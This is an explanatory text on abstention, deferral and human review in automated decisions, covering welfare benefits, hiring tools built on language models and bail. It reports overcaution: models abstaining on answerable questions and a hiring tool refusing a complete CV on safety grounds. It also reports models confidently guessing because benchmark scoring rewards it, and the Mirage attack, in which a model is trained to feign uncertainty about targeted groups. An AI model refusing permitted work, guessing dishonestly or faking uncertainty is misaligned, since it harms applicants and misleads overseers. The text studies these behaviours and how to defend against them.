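C. K. Chow, who worked on automatic character recognition, published the classic rule for abstaining in 1970. Let the penalty be 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct answer and d for abstaining and sending the case to review. If the most likely label has probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p. Abstaining therefore has the lower penalty when 1 − p is greater than d, which means when p is below 1 − d.

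With two labels, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a review is never worthwhile if its penalty is more than half the penalty for an error. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of d = 0.2, where d is the penalty for a review as a fraction of the penalty for an error. The system answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. It doesn't need the exact probability, because 0.88 and 0.96, for example, both lead to "yes".

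Suppose an error costs the agency 10 units and a review costs 1. Then d is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9. The application that scored 31 has a 69% probability of "reject", so it goes to an officer.

Suppose also that 8,000 of the month's 10,000 applications are above the threshold and the system gets 3% of them wrong, while 2,000 are below it and the system gets 25% of those wrong. That makes 740 errors, so this system is less accurate than the one in the review-gate example, which made 400.

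| Policy | Errors that remain | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 740 | 7,400 | 0 | 7,400 |
| Perfect reviewers check 2,000 random cases | 592 | 5,920 | 2,000 | 7,920 |
| Perfect reviewers check the 2,000 below the threshold | 240 | 2,400 | 2,000 | 4,400 |
| Reviewers who err 15% of the time check the same 2,000 | 540 | 5,400 | 2,000 | 7,400 |

At these prices, reviewing random cases costs more than it saves, even if the reviewers make no mistakes. Giving the same reviewers the 2,000 least certain cases cuts the total cost by 3,000, but that saving disappears if they get 15% of those cases wrong.

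Chow's rule needs a correction for reviewers who make mistakes. If a reviewer errs at rate h, the average loss from deferring is h + d, so the system should defer only when its own expected error is greater than h + d. Here, h + d is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, which lowers the confidence threshold from 0.9 to 0.75. The system's average error rate on the 2,000 deferred cases is exactly 25%, so deferring all of them does not reduce the total loss.

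The agency can still gain by deferring fewer cases. Suppose those cases fall into two groups of 1,000, and the system is wrong in 15% of the first group and 35% of the second. If officers review only the second group, errors stay at 540, but the cost of review falls from 2,000 to 1,000 and the total cost falls to 6,400.

The agency has to measure h on the cases it defers. An officer who gets 5% of ordinary files wrong may well get 15% of the ambiguous ones wrong. If the agency used the 5% figure, it would defer too many cases and might conclude that its officers were worse than the system.

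This section has so far assumed that both kinds of error cost the same, which is unlikely in welfare. Suppose a wrong rejection costs 20 units, a wrong grant 10 and a review 1, and that reviewers make no mistakes. The system should then reject without review only when the applicant's chance of qualifying is below 5%, and grant without review only when it is above 90%. Officers would review every case in between, which may be more files than four officers can read. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes methods that minimise the total cost while keeping the share of abstentions below a fixed limit. An agency with a fixed number of officers will probably need one of these methods.

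### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. With the threshold at 0.9, the agency's system has 80% coverage and a selective risk of 3%. When it answers every case, its selective risk is 7.4%. A vendor who advertises 97% accuracy without giving the coverage has told the agency very little, since almost any system can reach 99% by answering only the easiest cases.

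Each further abstention removes fewer errors than the last. According to *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), Chow showed that the slope of the curve of errors against abstentions equals the rejection threshold. For the agency, deferring the 100 applications closest to a score of 50 removes nearly 50 of the system's errors, while deferring 100 applications on which the system is 90% confident removes only about 10.

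In principle, 2,000 abstentions would be more than enough to remove all 740 errors, if the system ranked every wrong answer below every right one. In the example they remove 500. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) attributes gaps of this kind to five causes:

- outcomes that the available data cannot predict;
- a model too limited to capture the pattern;
- a poor ranking of cases by confidence;
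- chance variation in a finite sample;
- faults in the implementation, or a shift in the data.

This breakdown can help an agency decide whether to ask for a better model, a better confidence measure or another question on the form. But it weights all errors equally, so an agency that cares more about wrong rejections can't apply it directly.

### Calibration

Chow's rule works only if the system's probabilities are calibrated. In a calibrated system, for example, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The usual test sorts cases into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers.

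Averaging these gaps can hide the one that matters, which is the gap on the cases that are hardest to decide. Suppose the system's average confidence and accuracy are both 97% on the 8,000 cases above the threshold. On the other 2,000, its average confidence is 85% but its accuracy is only 75%. Weighted by the number of cases, the average gap is just 2 percentage points, although the system is overconfident by 10 points on the harder cases.

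Calibration errors matter most near the threshold. Suppose the system is 92% confident on each of 500 applications but gets 20% of them wrong. Answering them costs 1,000 units, while sending them to reviewers who make no mistakes would cost 500. A provider should therefore report calibration around the threshold that the deployer will use, separately for grants and rejections.

Good calibration is not enough to identify which files need review. If 60% of applicants qualify, a system that gives everyone a score of 60 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish one file from another. Recalibration, which adjusts the scores after training, usually stretches or compresses the scale without changing the order of the cases. It can correct the threshold, but a confident error will still rank too high for an officer to see it.

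### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one. It comes with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right label, and it requires, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. In its simplest form, the agency would build the sets as follows, allowing the right label to be missing 5% of the time:

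1. Take 999 past applications with known correct outcomes that the provider did not use in training.
2. For each one, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct outcome. A high number means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the 999 numbers and take the 950th smallest. For n applications and a permitted miss rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Suppose the number is 0.70.
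4. For a new application, include every label for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.70. That means every label with a probability of at least 30%.

An application that scores 12 gets the set {reject}, because "grant" has a probability of only 12%. The one that scored 31 gets {grant, reject}. A set with both labels rules nothing out, so the agency can treat it as an abstention and send the case to an officer. When there are more than two possible labels, a set with several labels can still give a partial answer, such as narrowing the diseases a scan might show from ten to two.

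The guarantee holds if the new application comes from the same population as the 999 old ones. Its number is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, and the set includes the correct label in 950 of those places.

However, the guarantee covers all the sets together, not the single-label sets alone. A set that contains both labels can't be wrong, so all the errors are in single-label sets. If 85% of applications get a single label and 5% of all sets are wrong, the error rate among single-label sets is 5/85, or about 5.9%. An agency that lets single-label cases through without review should use that figure, not 5%.

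The 95% is also an average over people. The sets could contain the right label for 97% of 9,000 applicants but only 77% of the other 1,000, and the average would still be 95%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) raises the same concern about subgroups of patients. It also explains that, without further assumptions about the data, a method that guaranteed 95% for each person would have to return infinitely wide ranges when predicting numbers. The equivalent for the agency would be to return both labels almost regardless of the application. Roughly, this is because no past applicant had exactly this person's details, and without assumptions the agency can't infer this person's outcome from those of similar people.

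An agency could instead equalise coverage by calculating a separate cut-off for each of a few large groups, but this can make the prediction sets more helpful for some groups than for others. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) reports experiments with human participants on three datasets. Prediction sets generally improved people's decisions, but on two of the datasets they did so more for some groups than for others. Equalising coverage widened that disparity and introduced one on the third dataset. This is probably because a group on which the model is weak needs larger sets to reach the same coverage, and larger sets are less helpful to the person deciding.

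### Learning where the reviewer is strong

Even with a single h added, Chow's rule assumes that a reviewer is equally reliable on every case. Suppose a model is bad at recognising a rare kind of melanoma, and the doctor who reviews its doubtful cases is even worse at it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) use this example in *Predict Responsibly* to argue that the model may do better to answer despite its uncertainty.

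Learning to defer trains the model on the reviewer's decisions as well as the correct answers. Each case the model answers adds the model's error to the total that training minimizes, and each case it passes on adds the reviewer's error. Older methods add a fixed penalty for every case passed on, which amounts to assuming that the reviewer is equally reliable on all cases.

Madras and colleagues tested the method on criminal records, to predict reoffending, and on health records. They simulated the reviewers with separate classifiers that had one extra piece of information. In one test on the criminal records, they reversed the reviewer's decisions about younger defendants with 30% probability, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The model that had learned to defer sent the reviewer more of the older defendants' cases and fewer of the younger ones'. The best combinations were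 more accurate than either the model or the reviewer alone. Real reviewers' weaknesses rarely follow such a clear pattern, so the gain in practice may well be smaller.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) adds "defer" as an extra label that the model can choose, and training rewards that choice on cases the expert got right. The ideal rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about the case. If asking the expert has a cost d, the model defers when its chance of error is at least h + d, where h is the expert's chance of error on that particular case.

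Training the model and the deferral rule together also changes what the model learns. Suppose officers assess self-employed applicants very well but students poorly. A simple model trained to perform well on all applicants may be mediocre on both groups, whereas a jointly trained one can specialize in students and leave the self-employed to the officers.

One of their experiments used small photographs, and used real people's labels to simulate an average human annotator. The last column below adds the agency's prices of 10 for an error and 1 for a review.

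| Who decides | Share the model answers | Model's accuracy on that share | Overall accuracy | Cost per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The annotator alone | 0% | n/a | 95.2% | 148 |
| Whichever of the two has the higher estimated confidence | 79.5% | 96.1% | 95.1% | 70 |
| Jointly trained model and annotator | 51.7% | 99.2% | 96.3% | 85 |

Joint training is the most accurate method, but it sends the annotator more than twice as many images as the confidence method does. At the agency's prices it is the more expensive of the two, and it would be cheaper only if an error cost more than about 23 times as much as a review. The experiment treated the annotator's time as free, but Mozannar and Sontag's approach can include a price for it, so the extra reviews don't count against the method itself. However, a provider who quotes only overall accuracy leaves out the officers' workload.

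Learning to defer also needs data that few agencies have, namely officers' decisions on cases where someone has independently established the correct answer. It would need new data whenever the officers change. Recent research addresses some of these problems. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for handling missing expert labels and controlling how much work each expert receives, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with a changing set of experts.

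### How deferral changes the reviewer's queue

A more basic problem is that deferral can affect the reviewer's accuracy. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first tested which cases three deferral methods pass to a reviewer. In a set of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up about 3% of the training data. When set to defer about 10% of all cases, the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class.

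The researchers then asked 226 people to each sort 150 galaxy images into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Some participants saw equal numbers of both, while others saw 90% of one kind and 10% of the other. Participants correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies when the split was even, 62% when most galaxies were smooth, and 79% when few were. People therefore did worse on whichever kind they saw most, although the split had no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy.

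This is the opposite of the pattern in airport screening, where people tend to miss rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. Their follow-up analysis fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The participants were recruited and paid through an online platform and got no feedback on their answers, so trained benefits officers might behave differently.

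Still, the finding matters to an agency that holds every recommended rejection, because its officers could see a long run of files that all deserve the same answer. The researchers suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven, which takes almost no effort. The agency could also add some files the system was confident about.

### Confident errors and changing data

If the insurance payout had been twice as large, the system might have scored the application 4 instead of 31, and at a threshold of 0.9 no officer would have seen it. A novelty filter would probably miss it too, because the file would look like an ordinary high-income applicant's. In the worked example, 240 errors of this kind remain no matter how good the reviewers are. Catching them requires information from outside the model, such as a rule that holds any application whose reported income is more than double the previous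 month's.

Changes in the data can also produce confident errors. Hendrickx and colleagues list drift, or gradual change in the data, as a source of novel cases. A filter can catch some of those, but it can't catch a change in what the same data means. If the government raises the income limit from €1,800 to €2,000, applicants with €1,900 now qualify, but the system will still reject them with high confidence because it was trained on thousands of cases under the old limit. The conformal guarantee also fails, because the old applications no longer represent the new ones. After a rule change like this, the agency should defer every case the change could affect until the provider has updated the system.

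The agency may not notice the errors. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) examines decisions where the correct outcome becomes known only for people who were accepted. A later check may show that somebody received a benefit wrongly, but if a wrongly rejected applicant doesn't appeal, nobody finds out. Another model can be used to predict the missing outcomes, but its errors then distort the results.

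Reviewing a random sample of confident cases is more direct. Checking 200 of the 8,000 each month would take 40 hours at 12 minutes per file. If the error rate is still 3%, officers should find about six errors. If they find 12, the rate has probably risen, and the agency should stop relying on the threshold until it knows why.

### Unequal effects on groups

Abstention can make a system more accurate overall while widening the gaps between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which models tend to learn a misleading shortcut. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have not yet been treated.

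In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers had the model abstain on half the cases instead of answering all of them. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% for the next group, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20. In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the lowest group fell as the model abstained more.

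That fall in accuracy occurs because abstention first removes the cases with the lowest confidence, on which the model is right about half the time. If the model is right less than half the time on a group as a whole, removing those cases lowers its accuracy on the rest of the group. Jones and colleagues prove this for models whose confidence follows certain common symmetrical patterns.

They measured accuracy only on the cases that the model answered. A good reviewer might narrow the gap across the whole process by deciding the deferred cases correctly, but adding a fair reviewer doesn't guarantee a fair result. In an experiment on detecting offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other tweets. The difference was 0.226 for the model alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both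 kinds. When the system deferred by comparing confidence, the difference for the two together was 0.449.

The deferred applicants also have to wait. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), predictive uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention affects some groups more than others. Suppose 1,000 of the agency's applicants have irregular earnings and the system defers 450 of them, along with 1,550 of the other 9,000. Then 45% of the first group wait for an officer, compared with 17% of everyone else. The officer's decisions may be more accurate, but the applicants still have to pay rent while they wait.

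Forcing a system to answer every case does not necessarily make it fairer. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a classifier that must decide every case can't always meet certain fairness criteria, such as equal error rates across groups. The paper's own method uses evidence from broader groups to decide cases in small ones, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent answer. Fewer people should then have to wait for a decision merely because their group is small, but this depends on the broader group being a good guide to the smaller one.

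When Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise the error on the worst-off group instead of the average error, abstention improved accuracy for every group, though small gaps remained on two datasets. This method requires data on people's groups during training, which an agency may not have. An agency that has it should at least measure coverage, selective risk and waiting time separately for each group before setting a threshold.

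These measurements would also help expose deliberate abuse. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes an attack called Mirage, in which a dishonest institution trains a model to be falsely uncertain about people it wants to disadvantage. The model stays accurate, so an ordinary accuracy test would not detect the attack, but those people's cases keep going to a slow queue. The proposed defence includes cryptographic proof that the reported confidence came from the deployed model, without revealing how the model works. An agency without that technology can still compare confidence with accuracy in each group. If the system reports 60% confidence on a group's applications but gets 95% of them right, the agency should ask the provider why.

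## Abstention in language models

The welfare agency's system chooses between two labels, so its designer can add "no recommendation" as a third. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, builds an answer one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be part of a word), so it has no list of labels to extend. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next word is and picks one, so there is always a next word. "I don't know" is another string of words, and the model produces it only if those words are likely to follow the question.

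In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A company that builds a hiring tool on such a model has to add a "no answer" state itself.

### A probable sentence and a true one

A model's probability for a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. Suppose a hiring tool has to state when an applicant left her last job. It gives "She left in March" a probability of 40%, "Her contract ended in March" 30%, "March" 20% and "She left in May" 10%. No single answer gets more than 40%, although the three with March total 90%. Longer sentences also tend to get lower probabilities. Ten words with a probability of 90% each make a sentence with a probability of 35%, whether or not it is true.

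The number also measures how well the words fit the text the model learned from, and a widespread mistake can fit better than the truth. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that even flawless training text would not prevent errors. Birthdays, unlike spelling, do not follow patterns that a model can learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of them wrong after the first stage of training.

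Kalai and colleagues point out that such errors are not inevitable, because a program that answers questions from a database, does arithmetic and returns "I don't know" to everything else never invents a fact. The difficulty is making a model abstain while keeping it able to answer a much wider range of questions than that program can.

### Five ways to obtain an abstention

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Extra computation |
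|---|---|---|---|
| Training on refusals to guess | Questions paired with an answer or "I don't know" | A model that sometimes writes "I don't know" | A lot during training, almost none per answer |
| Stated confidence | The question and a request for a probability | An answer with a percentage | A few more words |
| Agreement between samples | The same question, several times | A measure of how far the answers agree | A full answer per sample, plus the comparison |
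| Probe of internal activations | Numbers from inside the model as it processes the question | A score for answering or abstaining | Very little, once someone has built the probe |
| Separate checker | The answer and the documents it should rest on | "Supported" or "not supported" | At least one more model run, sometimes a search |

Models can be trained to abstain using examples. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source models, marked a question "I don't know" if its answer depended on a particular source or an unstated date. It then generated four attempts at each question and kept only the fully correct answers and the abstentions. However, a model may learn to abstain only on the kinds of question it was trained on. For example, training on questions about outdated statistics may do little to teach it to abstain when a CV is missing a page.

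Asking a model to state its confidence takes the fewest resources of any method, but the model generates the percentage as text, like the rest of its answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which stated confidence performed poorly or did not carry over to new tasks, and one in which larger models gave better-calibrated probabilities when given the right prompt. A provider therefore has to check the calibration on its own cases.

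Comparing samples avoids relying on the model's description of itself. One such method, semantic entropy, groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "March" and "Her contract ended in March" count as the same answer. If a share pᵢ of the samples falls into group i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Ten answers that all mean March give an entropy of 0, eight for March and two for May give 0.72, and two for each of five months give 2.32. The system abstains when the entropy exceeds a chosen limit.

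This method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, because ten identical wrong answers also give a score of 0. Questions that have no answer are a separate problem. Asked when an applicant finished her doctorate, a model might consistently answer 2016 even though she never started one. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) argues that detecting such questions takes a different signal from detecting wrong answers, and that a single limit on uncertainty cannot do both.

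A probe may catch some of these cases. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, carry internal signs that a problem is unsolvable, but these signs often don't show in the answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) tested an internal score on ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The score still pointed towards answering on some unanswerable questions. Probes also need access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a closed model over the internet normally don't have.

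A separate checker can compare each claim with the CV, but it can also make mistakes, and a similar model may share the first one's errors. Supplying documents doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain at the right times. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tests models on questions about supplied documents, Claude Sonnet 4 abstained every time the documents contradicted each other, while many other models relied on one source. But it also abstained on 26% of the questions in the main test set, even though the documents contained enough information to answer them. GPT-5 abstained on 6.5% of those questions.

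### Scoring that rewards a guess

Models still guess despite the many methods for abstention, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives only partial credit. When a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Abstaining always earns 0, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever there is any chance of being right.

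Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, guesses the other 40 and gets 10 of them right. It scores 70. An identical model that abstains on those 40 scores only 60, even though it makes no errors and the first model makes 30.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. The average score for answering is then

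p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The denominator is positive, so answering is better than abstaining only when p is greater than t. This is Chow's rule with a review penalty of d = 1 − t.

For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2, which would make answering worthwhile from 67%. With the 3-point penalty, a model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. The model that guessed on 40 questions now scores 70 − 90 = −20, and the one that abstained still scores 60.

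In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of stating penalties for wrong answers, using 4,326 factual questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple form of sample agreement, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Without stated penalties, this method cut Gemini's wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of all questions, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested.

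Stating the rule did not make the models abstain often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the agreement check, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment shows that ordinary scoring discourages a method that reduces errors. It doesn't prove that scoring is the main reason models guess. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models under both rules. Still, an employer can use the formula when testing a hiring tool on its own files, with a threshold that reflects how much an error harms an applicant.

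### What AbstentionBench measured

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. A question could be unanswerable for any of six reasons:

- nobody knows the answer;
- it rests on a false premise;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the context lacks a necessary fact;
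- it is unclear what the user wants.

One unanswerable question gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks for the dose without giving the dog's weight. The researchers made other questions unanswerable by deleting the context from maths and science problems. A second language model judged whether each response was an abstention and was right 88% of the time on a sample that people had labelled.

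The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Model size hardly mattered, since Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well.

Training models to reason made abstention worse. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models. It fell even in maths and science, where reasoning training improves accuracy. Raising one reasoning model's token budget for reasoning from 512 to 4,096 made its answers more accurate but left abstention unchanged or worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

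The intermediate steps often contained doubts that the final answer left out. Counting those doubts as abstentions would catch more unanswerable questions, but also flag more answerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards definite, verifiably correct answers, which is close to Kalai's argument about tests. Describing when to abstain in a system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's question) helped both kinds of model, with little increase in needless abstention. A provider can try that first because it needs no retraining.

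### Results for newer models

Those tests used older models, such as GPT-4o and o1, but the effect of reasoning has persisted in at least one newer family. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on planning a robot's actions from a picture and an instruction, which sometimes referred to something missing from the picture. Across 6,069 tasks, the models' abstention rates ranged from 9% to 39%. In the GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning effort reduced abstention, while model size made little difference.

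How much reasoning training reduces abstention may depend on what the training rewards. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that developers can limit the reduction by rewarding efficient reasoning.

Some models now abstain very often. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question came in two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions included an option to abstain.

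When the right answer was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time, the Claude models between 36% and 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and Astra (11.1 points).

Astra had the best overall score, with 54% correct. But a program that abstained every time would score 50%, because abstaining is right on half the items. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model can tell when to abstain. However, the benchmark counts any abstention as wrong when the right answer is available, even if the model cannot identify it. In a hiring tool, sending such a case to a person would be the right result.

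### Refusing for safety reasons

A model can also decline a request it has enough information to answer. Developers train models to refuse some requests for safety, policy or copyright reasons, and Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish these refusals from abstention under uncertainty. For example, a hiring tool might refuse to assess a mine-clearance engineer because her CV describes how she handled explosives, even though her application is complete.

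Suppose a log records "no answer" for 60 of 2,000 applications, of which 45 lack a document and 15 triggered a safety refusal. A recruiter who assumes that all 60 are incomplete will ask 15 people for documents they have already sent. If the model's developer then tightens its safety rules and refusals rise from 15 to 40, it will look as if more applicants are sending incomplete applications. The overseer needs at least three separate codes, for missing information, safety refusals and technical failures, because each needs a different fix.

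Sorting free text into these codes afterwards is unreliable. Suppose a judge model correctly classifies 88% of abstentions and 88% of ordinary answers. Among 2,000 responses with 60 real abstentions, it would correctly flag about 53 abstentions and wrongly flag about 233 ordinary answers, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) avoids this problem by training the model to return a literal "I don't know" in a fixed format, which ordinary software can detect by exact match. A hiring tool could require a status field in every response and treat an empty or invalid field as a technical failure.

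### A language model that ranks job applicants

Recruitment tools are normally high-risk under point 4(a) of the AI Act's Annex III. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes a five-stage process. Software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into lists of numbers, scores how well each applicant matches the job, and draws up a shortlist. A recruiter then makes the decision. The scoring stage can also use a language model's recommendation directly.

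The paper considers a provider that uses another company's model without training it further. If the model is closed, the provider cannot use two of the five methods, training and probes, but it can still use stated confidence, repeated samples and a separate checker. The provider remains responsible for the finished system's compliance.

In a ranking, abstention can mean declining to put certain applicants in order. Suppose 200 people apply and the recruiter wants a shortlist of 20. The tool ranks them five times, with the CVs supplied in a different order each time. Fourteen applicants are in the top 20 every time, 170 never are, and 16 are in some of the time. The tool can return the 14 and let the recruiter choose six more from the 16, instead of returning one exact order. This takes five times the computation and gives the recruiter 16 more CVs to read. It won't help an applicant whom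 the model underrates in every run.

If the tool can't assess an applicant at all, it should put them in a separate unranked group, which the recruiter reads before filling the 20 places. Ranking them last would amount to rejecting them, as in the benefits queue.

A missing document is easier to handle, because ordinary software can check for a required certificate before the language model runs. If the certificate is absent, the tool should return "certificate missing" and ask the applicant for it, since a model given an incomplete file may invent the missing part. To test how a model handles unfamiliar qualifications, a provider could put invented certificates into test CVs and count how often the model treats them as genuine. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour on concepts that don't exist is a good guide to its behaviour on rare real ones.

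Errors in extracting the text are harder to catch. Extraction remains difficult because CVs vary so much in layout and wording. If the software reads straight across a two-column CV, it may attach the dates of a summer job to a ten-year career. The model then receives a work history that is clear and complete but false. Repeated samples from the model will agree, and a checker that sees only the extracted text will find every claim supported.

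The tool therefore has to compare the extracted text with the original file. It can run a second extraction program and abstain when the two results differ on dates or employers, though both programs may fail on the same unusual layout. Applicants are more likely to notice such errors, so the tool should show them the extracted fields and let them correct any mistakes before it ranks anyone.

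## How well people use the power to override

A review gate or an abstention sends a case to a person, but it does not ensure that the person refuses the right outputs. The field evidence on how well people do this is mixed. Workers on an American child-abuse hotline caught many faulty scores, while most bail judges in another study did worse than the algorithm they overrode.

### Two kinds of mistake

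Automation bias leads overseers to accept wrong outputs. When they reject correct ones, the cause is often algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a system after seeing it fail.

The second mistake is easy to underrate because most outputs are right. Suppose the system is wrong in a share e of cases, and the overseer overrides a share c of its wrong outputs and a share f of its right ones. If the only possible answers are "grant" and "reject", overriding a wrong output corrects it and overriding a right one creates an error. The error rate after review is then

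e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

Review reduces errors only if c/f is greater than (1 − e)/e, where e is the system's error rate, c is the share of wrong recommendations the officer overrides, and f is the share of right ones she overrides. She must be more than 24 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one if the system is wrong 4% of the time, and more than three times as likely if it is wrong 25% of the time.

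The table applies this to the welfare agency's 10,000 monthly applications, where 400 recommendations are wrong, and to a batch of 2,000 doubtful cases, where 500 are wrong.

| Officer | Errors left in 10,000 ordinary cases | Errors left in 2,000 doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 400 | 500 |
| Overrides 50% of wrong outputs and 1% of right ones | 296 | 265 |
| Overrides 80% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones | 560 | 175 |

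The most suspicious officer reduces errors the most on doubtful cases, but on ordinary cases she leaves more errors than an officer who accepts every output. This is another reason to send officers the cases the system is unsure about, although they will probably make more mistakes on those than the table assumes. The count also treats all errors as equally harmful. If wrong rejections do much more harm than wrong grants, an officer whose mistakes are nearly all wrong grants may be worth having even when she increases the total number of errors.

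### Faulty scores on a child-abuse hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its hotline workers a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children involved. The workers decide which calls the county should investigate. A technical fault fed the tool wrong data, often zeros from the county's databases, so some of the scores the workers saw were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

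The workers did well when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those with understated scores for investigation, compared with around 30% of the others. Investigators then found that more than half of the understated cases needed services, compared with 15% of the rest. The workers clearly weren't just following the score, but they may have been reacting to something else about those families, because the fault affected some kinds of case more than others.

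The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. If a child's risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the tool flagged the call for investigation, and a worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval. Workers sent 66% of all flagged calls for investigation, but only 57% of those the tool flagged by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that workers could spot a bad flag even when overriding it took extra effort.

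A follow-up by the same researchers, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), was less encouraging on this point. It controlled for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. Workers seemed more likely to investigate a call with a mistaken flag than a similar call without one, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the paper's 1% threshold for statistical significance. The sample included only 41 wrongly flagged calls, and a percentage based on so few can easily be off by 15 points. The two papers are compatible, since workers may have discounted the mistaken flags without ignoring them.

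The workers also prevented the tool from widening a racial gap in investigations. If the tool had decided alone, investigating the same share of calls, it would have sent 66% of referrals involving Black children for investigation and 51% of the others. The workers using it sent 62% and 53%, a gap of nine percentage points, which was the same as before the county introduced the tool.

### Bail judges who did worse than the algorithm

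*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm estimated the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

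Comparing judges by how many released defendants missed court or were arrested would favour strict judges, because they release few people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested. If only 13 of the 80 defendants the algorithm rated safest would have done so, the judge's overrides made the outcome worse, regardless of how many defendants should be released.

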